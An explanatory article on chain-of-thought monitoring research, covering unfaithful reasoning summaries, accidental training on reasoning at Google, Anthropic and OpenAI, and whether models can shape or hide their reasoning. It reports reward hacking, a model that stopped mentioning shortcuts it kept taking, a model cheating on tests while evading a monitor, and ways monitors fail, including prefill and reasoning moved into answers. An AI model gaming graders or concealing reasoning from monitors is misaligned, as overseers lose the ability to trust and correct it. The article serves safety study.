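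Signatures also don't stop forged reasoning in plain text. The server checks signatures on thinking blocks, but a web page arrives as unsigned tool output. Anthropic advises developers to send untrusted files only as tool results. This gives the model the correct label but doesn't guarantee that the model relies on it. Ye et al. and Illendula et al. tested forgery on other companies' models, so their results don't show how well Claude resists it.

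A signature also doesn't show that the reasoning is faithful, meaning that it describes how the model reached its answer. Panfilov and colleagues compared a summary of Opus 4.8's reasoning with the text they recovered for a geometry problem from the 2025 AIME. The summary begins with the law of cosines and describes steady progress. In the recovered text, the model first recognises the problem as a known one and gives the correct answer, 60, before any calculation. The later steps may therefore have had little to do with how the model found the answer, and a developer who read only the summary would not have known that the answer came first.

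The researchers saw a "considerable number" of unfaithful summaries but did not measure how common they were. They also found that some GPT-5 reasoning consists of fragments that people would find hard to follow, which a fluent summary could hide. Anthropic says its summaries preserve the key ideas, but developers cannot check this because they do not have the full text.

Panfilov and colleagues suggest that providers could eventually stop encrypting the reasoning of older models, so that many more people could look for problems in it. Competitors would have less to gain from copying an outdated model, although the reasoning could still contain harmful information that does not appear in the model's answers.

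## Gemini 4 Argon: a training error and the monitoring of marked reasoning

Developers who use Claude or GPT models see at most a summary of the reasoning, but the companies that run the models can log and read all of it, and their monitors can use the markers to find it. The companies can also use the markers during training to exempt reasoning from reward and penalty, so that training does not directly push the model to make its reasoning look good.

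*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports that this exemption failed in one training run, when Google accidentally let a penalty for taking shortcuts apply to the model's written reasoning. The model wrote less about its shortcuts but did not take fewer of them.

### Why the reasoning is worth reading

Researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations make the general case for monitoring in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025). When a monitor flags something suspicious, the system can block the response, replace it with a safer action or send it for closer review. The version that Zhu and colleagues built for DeepSeek-R1 responds by closing the reasoning block.

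Korbak and colleagues give two reasons why this can work. The first is that some tasks are too hard for a model to do without writing. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all leading models, information moves only from earlier layers to later ones while the model computes a token. To build on a result from its last layers, the model has to write something down and read it back, so any long chain of steps must pass through the text. The second is that models often reason in writing even when an easier task doesn't require it, which is useful to a monitor but less dependable.

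A model's reasoning can reveal its misbehaviour surprisingly clearly. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues studied reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in how its work is graded. GPT-4o, a weaker model, read the reasoning of OpenAI's o3-mini during programming tasks and flagged the hacking effectively. Reading the reasoning can be far more effective than watching only actions and answers. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reaches the same conclusion.

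None of this guarantees that the incriminating reasoning appears in the text. A model could write down the harmless steps of a hard task and leave out the rest, and some harmful actions need little reasoning. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) reports failures of this kind, in which a model needed its written reasoning to reach an answer but the text did not reveal a key influence on that answer. Korbak and colleagues therefore recommend using monitoring alongside other safety measures.

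### What the penalty changed

Google's figures are in its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes on the forum LessWrong. The training run was small and not part of any production model, so the figures do not describe Gemini 4 Argon itself. Google analysed the run afterwards to estimate what training on reasoning does:

| Measure | Change over the run |
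|---|---|
| Features of the solutions associated with reward hacking | Up 26% |
| Frequency of hacking-related terms | Down 61% |
| Share of reward hacks that the model did not mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

The number of shortcuts that the model discussed openly probably fell by much less than 61%. Suppose the model took 1,000 shortcuts at the start and, going by the 26% rise, 1,260 in the same number of attempts at the end. Unmentioned shortcuts would then have risen from 112 to about 459, while openly discussed ones would have fallen from 888 to about 801, or by 10%. This calculation is rough, because the features that rose by 26% are signs of hacking and not a count of hacks, but it suggests that the model mostly wrote fewer telltale words about each shortcut.

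Someone tracking only those words during training would have concluded that hacking had fallen by more than half. A monitor that caught every open mention would have missed about four times as many shortcuts at the end of training as at the start.

A single run can't show that the penalty caused these changes, since a model's reasoning may become terser in training for other reasons. But in a comparable run from after Google had removed the reasoning from view, the amount of talk about hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty suppressed the talk.

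The comparison run is weaker evidence about the rest. Cheng's quotation doesn't include its hacking rate or unmentioned share, so the 26% rise might have happened without the penalty. If hacking rose in both runs, a constant amount of talk would mean the unmentioned share probably grew in both, though by less without the penalty. "Comparable" runs may also differ in other ways. A controlled experiment would train several copies of one model from the same starting point and apply the penalty to the reasoning in half of them.

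The result agrees with OpenAI's earlier finding that penalising bad thoughts can teach a model to hide them. Google presents the case as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

### Similar errors at Anthropic and OpenAI

Other laboratories have also accidentally exposed reasoning to grading. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, a forum post about chain of thought (CoT), collects Anthropic's own disclosures. Comments on the post add Opus 4.7 and 4.8 to the list.

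| Model | How much training exposed the reasoning |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Amount not given; Anthropic apparently had no clear policy against it |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (an earlier, separate error) | Less than 0.01% of samples, mostly near the end |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and Mythos Preview | About 8% of episodes |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7.8% of episodes |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Much less than Opus 4.7 |
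| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 1.5% of attempts |

The 8% error affected office work, tasks in which Claude operated a computer through its screen, and a small set of science and engineering tasks. One commenter argued that the grade in such tasks depends only on whether the model finished the job, so the exposed reasoning would have had no effect. Another replied that a grading model might well mark down a stated intention to cheat. Anthropic's description of the error does not establish whether the exposed reasoning was penalized.

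The change from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 offers some indirect evidence. According to Anthropic's system card, as quoted in the comments, the large drop in exposure did not significantly change how well the model evaded notice in sabotage tests or how well its reasoning revealed the steps it had used. However, these are different models, and the later one may have learned habits from text that earlier models wrote.

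Redwood Research, an outside AI safety research group that saw OpenAI's account before publication, assessed the OpenAI case in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. The graders were language models that read and scored each attempt, and some of them could see the reasoning. OpenAI found that seeing the reasoning had no easily measurable effect on the scores they gave.

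OpenAI also found that its monitorability score stayed fairly constant during the affected training. The score comes from a set of tests, most of which Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, have released. Their metric multiplies two rates:

g² = (share of true cases flagged) × (share of other cases left unflagged)

A monitor that flags 90% of the cases it should and passes 80% of the others scores 0.72, and one that flags everything scores 0.

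Redwood accepts that this evidence rules out a large effect but argues that a narrow one could have gone unnoticed. If the model mentioned a wish for power in 0.1% of the affected attempts, and the graders lowered its score only in those attempts, the penalty would apply to 15 attempts in every million (the review gives a figure ten times higher, apparently by mistake). That is too few to change the average score, but training runs are now so large that it might still teach a model to stop mentioning such goals. The reviewer estimated that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the concern the error would otherwise have raised, and noted that the conclusion depends partly on trusting OpenAI.

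Developers can test whether their exemption works. The post about Anthropic suggests changing only the reasoning in finished attempts and checking whether the reward changes. OpenAI found its own error with an automated system that searches for this kind of exposure. Such tests are worth running even when the grader is supposed to receive only the answer, because it would still read the reasoning if a parser put it in the answer field, as DeepSeek's server did with R1.

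### How training the answer changes the reasoning

Even a perfect exemption leaves the reasoning open to indirect pressure. As before, let x be the question, T the reasoning and A the answer. Suppose that the reward R depends on the answer alone. In the basic form of reinforcement learning, the change to the model's weights follows the gradient

∇J = E[R(A) × (∇ log π(T | x) + ∇ log π(A | x, T))]

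where J is the expected reward and E is an average over many attempts. The reward multiplies both terms in the brackets. Training therefore makes the reasoning that came before a successful answer more likely, along with the answer itself. An exemption keeps T out of R, but it can't remove the T term without preventing the model from learning to reason better.

Korbak and colleagues describe other ways training can shape the reasoning. The same weights write the reasoning and the answer, so a model that learns to make its answers look good may start to write its reasoning in the same way. If human raters see the reasoning, it may influence how they judge the answers. If developers use a monitor to find and repair flawed training tasks, they may end up favouring models whose hacking the monitor misses over successive runs.

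Redwood thinks this spillover may be more important than the small amount of accidental grading at OpenAI. Experiments have found it, and the 2025 paper *Output supervision can obfuscate the chain of thought*, cited in *The First Few Tokens Matter* (Van Deventer, Troitskii and Ruis, 2026), is named after the finding.

Training that rewards only the final answer can also make reasoning easier to monitor. Several researchers had noticed that this happens early in training on tasks whose answers a program can check. Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, tested this across several model families and kinds of training data. The improvement depended strongly on the data, and varied tasks and instruction-following examples were critical. A model could also become better at reasoning without becoming more transparent. Xiong and colleagues attribute the gains mainly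 to more predictable responses and closer attention to the prompt. They did not find that answers depended more on the reasoning after training, so the reasoning may become easier to read without becoming a more accurate account of how the model reached its answer.

Training can affect some properties of a model's reasoning much more than others. In Google's comparison run, the amount of talk about hacking barely changed. But in OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*, reinforcement learning on mathematics reduced a small OLMo model's ability to follow instructions about its reasoning by more than a factor of ten. A developer who tests only one property after training could easily miss a change in another.

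### Whether models can shape their reasoning on request

That ability matters because a model that knows about a monitor might try to deceive it through its written reasoning. In 2025, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, described a Google DeepMind experiment in which a model had to solve a hard science problem while making its reasoning appear to be about a different subject. A monitor checked the reasoning for signs of the science problem. Neither Gemini 2.0 Flash nor Gemini 2.5 Pro could evade the monitor on its own.

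OpenAI tested 13 models on more than 13,000 tasks. Each task combined a problem from an existing benchmark with an instruction about the reasoning, such as to use only lowercase letters or avoid certain words. The models complied in 0.1% to 15.4% of cases, although they follow such instructions much more readily in their answers. Often a model noted in its reasoning that it was breaking the instruction but kept breaking it. Larger models complied somewhat more, and longer reasoning reduced compliance. Telling the models that someone was monitoring them raised compliance slightly.

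OpenAI considers these low scores good news for monitoring. Van Deventer and colleagues offer a less reassuring explanation, that models have trouble starting their reasoning in an unusual way. Right after the opening thinking tag, Qwen3-32B gives the word "Okay" a probability of 99.89%. An instruction to write in a particular style lowers this only to 99.40%. The instruction makes suitable first words more likely, but not enough for the model to produce them.

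The researchers then prevented two models from starting with "Okay" or "Alright". Average compliance over eight kinds of instruction, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose sharply:

| Condition | Qwen3-32B | OLMo-3.1-32B-Think |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction only | 0.078 | 0.029 |
| Usual first words banned | 0.254 | 0.225 |
| Words banned, with an example in the prompt | 0.490 | 0.374 |

Writing just one suitable word after the opening tag also had a substantial effect. An operator, or anyone else with access to prefill, can therefore control the style of the reasoning much better than the benchmark scores imply. The scores may also be a poor measure of concealment, since a model can begin with "Okay" as usual and still leave out a fact or add a misleading one.

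Two of the eight instructions, to omit a certain word and to avoid the first person, are closer to concealment because they ask the model to leave something out. A supplied opening had little effect on word omission. Across twelve models, those that did well on these two instructions tended to do worse on the other six and to have less informative reasoning in a physics test, where a monitor had to work out which theorems the model had used. The correlations with that test were −0.55 for omitting a word and −0.37 for avoiding the first person, compared with 0.29 to 0.74 for the other instructions. With only twelve models, a correlation must be beyond about ±0.59 to be statistically significant on its own, so the two negative ones are only suggestive. None of these experiments tested a model that was trying to hide something for its own reasons.

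Google's models may not score as low as other companies' models. Cheng reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro controls its reasoning better than any other current model on OpenAI's benchmark, and that Gemini models generally do better than OpenAI's. This is one forum user's reading of benchmark results, but Google could easily confirm or correct it.

### Training the reasoning to be more informative

Some training on the reasoning may help a monitor. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, reward a model for reasoning that makes its answer easier to predict. For each question, they sample several attempts and compare how likely the answer is after its own reasoning with how likely it is after the reasoning from all the attempts:

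r = (1/|A|) × [log π(A | x, T) − log(average over k of π(A | x, Tₖ))]

Here |A| is the length of the answer, and T₁, T₂, … are the sampled pieces of reasoning. If the answer is equally likely after each of them, the reasoning contains no information specific to that answer and the reward is zero. The training concentrates on the least informative reasoning. It also limits how far the answers that follow a given piece of reasoning can change, which discourages the model from developing a private code.

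Like an exemption, this method relies on the boundary between reasoning and answer tokens, because the reward changes only how the model writes the reasoning tokens and the limit applies only to the answer tokens.

Anwar and colleagues first trained gpt-oss-120b to reason more briefly, as a developer might to save money. On a set of hard science questions, a judge model's score for the completeness and clarity of the reasoning fell from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4. The new training then recovered 56% of that loss and kept 80% of the reduction in length.

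A harder test used a small Qwen model that had learned to cheat on programming tests while evading a monitor. The monitor caught 1.4% of the cheating before the new training and 37.4% after it, while false alarms rose from 2.9% to 3.9%. Rewarding longer reasoning instead raised detection to only 3.9%, so length explains little of the gain. Without the limit on how the answers could change, detection reached 54.5%, but false alarms rose to 20.1%.

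The monitor still missed more than three in five cases, so it would be better not to teach the model to hide its cheating. But the result is evidence against a rule that developers should never train on reasoning. Google's penalty encouraged the model to remove particular content, while this reward doesn't depend on whether the content is good or bad. Korbak and colleagues also say that training on reasoning may be justified if it makes a model much safer and only slightly harder to monitor.

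### Reasoning outside the marked phase

The tests of R1 and Qwen3 showed that models can do part of their reasoning in the answer, where a monitor that reads only the marked phase will miss it.

One contributor to the forum post about Anthropic guesses that Claude does not distinguish strongly between its thinking field and its answer, and sometimes reasons in the answer. If so, ordinary training of Claude's answers would also train its reasoning, even without a software error. The contributor thinks this has affected Claude's reasoning more than the accidental exposure did, and that Claude writes out much less of its reasoning than OpenAI's models do. These are a user's impressions, and the post gives no measurements.

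There is stronger evidence that Claude's marked reasoning can be incomplete. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained a system at Anthropic to describe a model's internal activity in words. A second part of the system reconstructed the activity from the description, so training favored descriptions that contained real information. During safety tests of Claude Opus 4.6, they found cases in which the internal activity indicated that the model was being tested, but the model didn't write this. The finding, which other methods supported, shows that Claude can leave relevant information unwritten, but not that it moves its reasoning into the answer.

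Agents have more places to work through a problem, such as code comments, a notes file or the text of a tool call, and gpt-oss writes some of its plans in messages for the user. The measurements on R1 and Qwen3 used mathematics and science questions, so they don't show how often this happens in agents' work. A marker-based exemption can't protect reasoning in a code comment, because the grader has to read the code. Developers could delete comments before grading, but then the model would get no credit for explaining its code well.

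Monitors should therefore read answers, tool calls and files as well as the marked phase. They still need to read the marked phase because chatbots sometimes leak private data only in their reasoning.

Reasoning in the answer also complicates a basic safety test. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) argues that developers who want to rely on monitoring must first establish what dangerous things a model can do without written reasoning. Testers can try to measure this by closing the thinking block at once, but if the model then reasons in its answer, they only measure what it can do with somewhat less written reasoning. They therefore have to limit or inspect the answer too.

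New designs could reduce the amount of reasoning that models need to write. Korbak and colleagues warned in 2025 that models that can work through long chains of steps internally might not need to write any of them down. In September 2026, Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relayed a TechCrunch report that OpenAI's Astra model would use a technique called "recurrent depth", which lets it work outside the usual step-by-step reasoning. A model that does more of its work this way could still put its thinking markers in the right places but write less of its reasoning between them.
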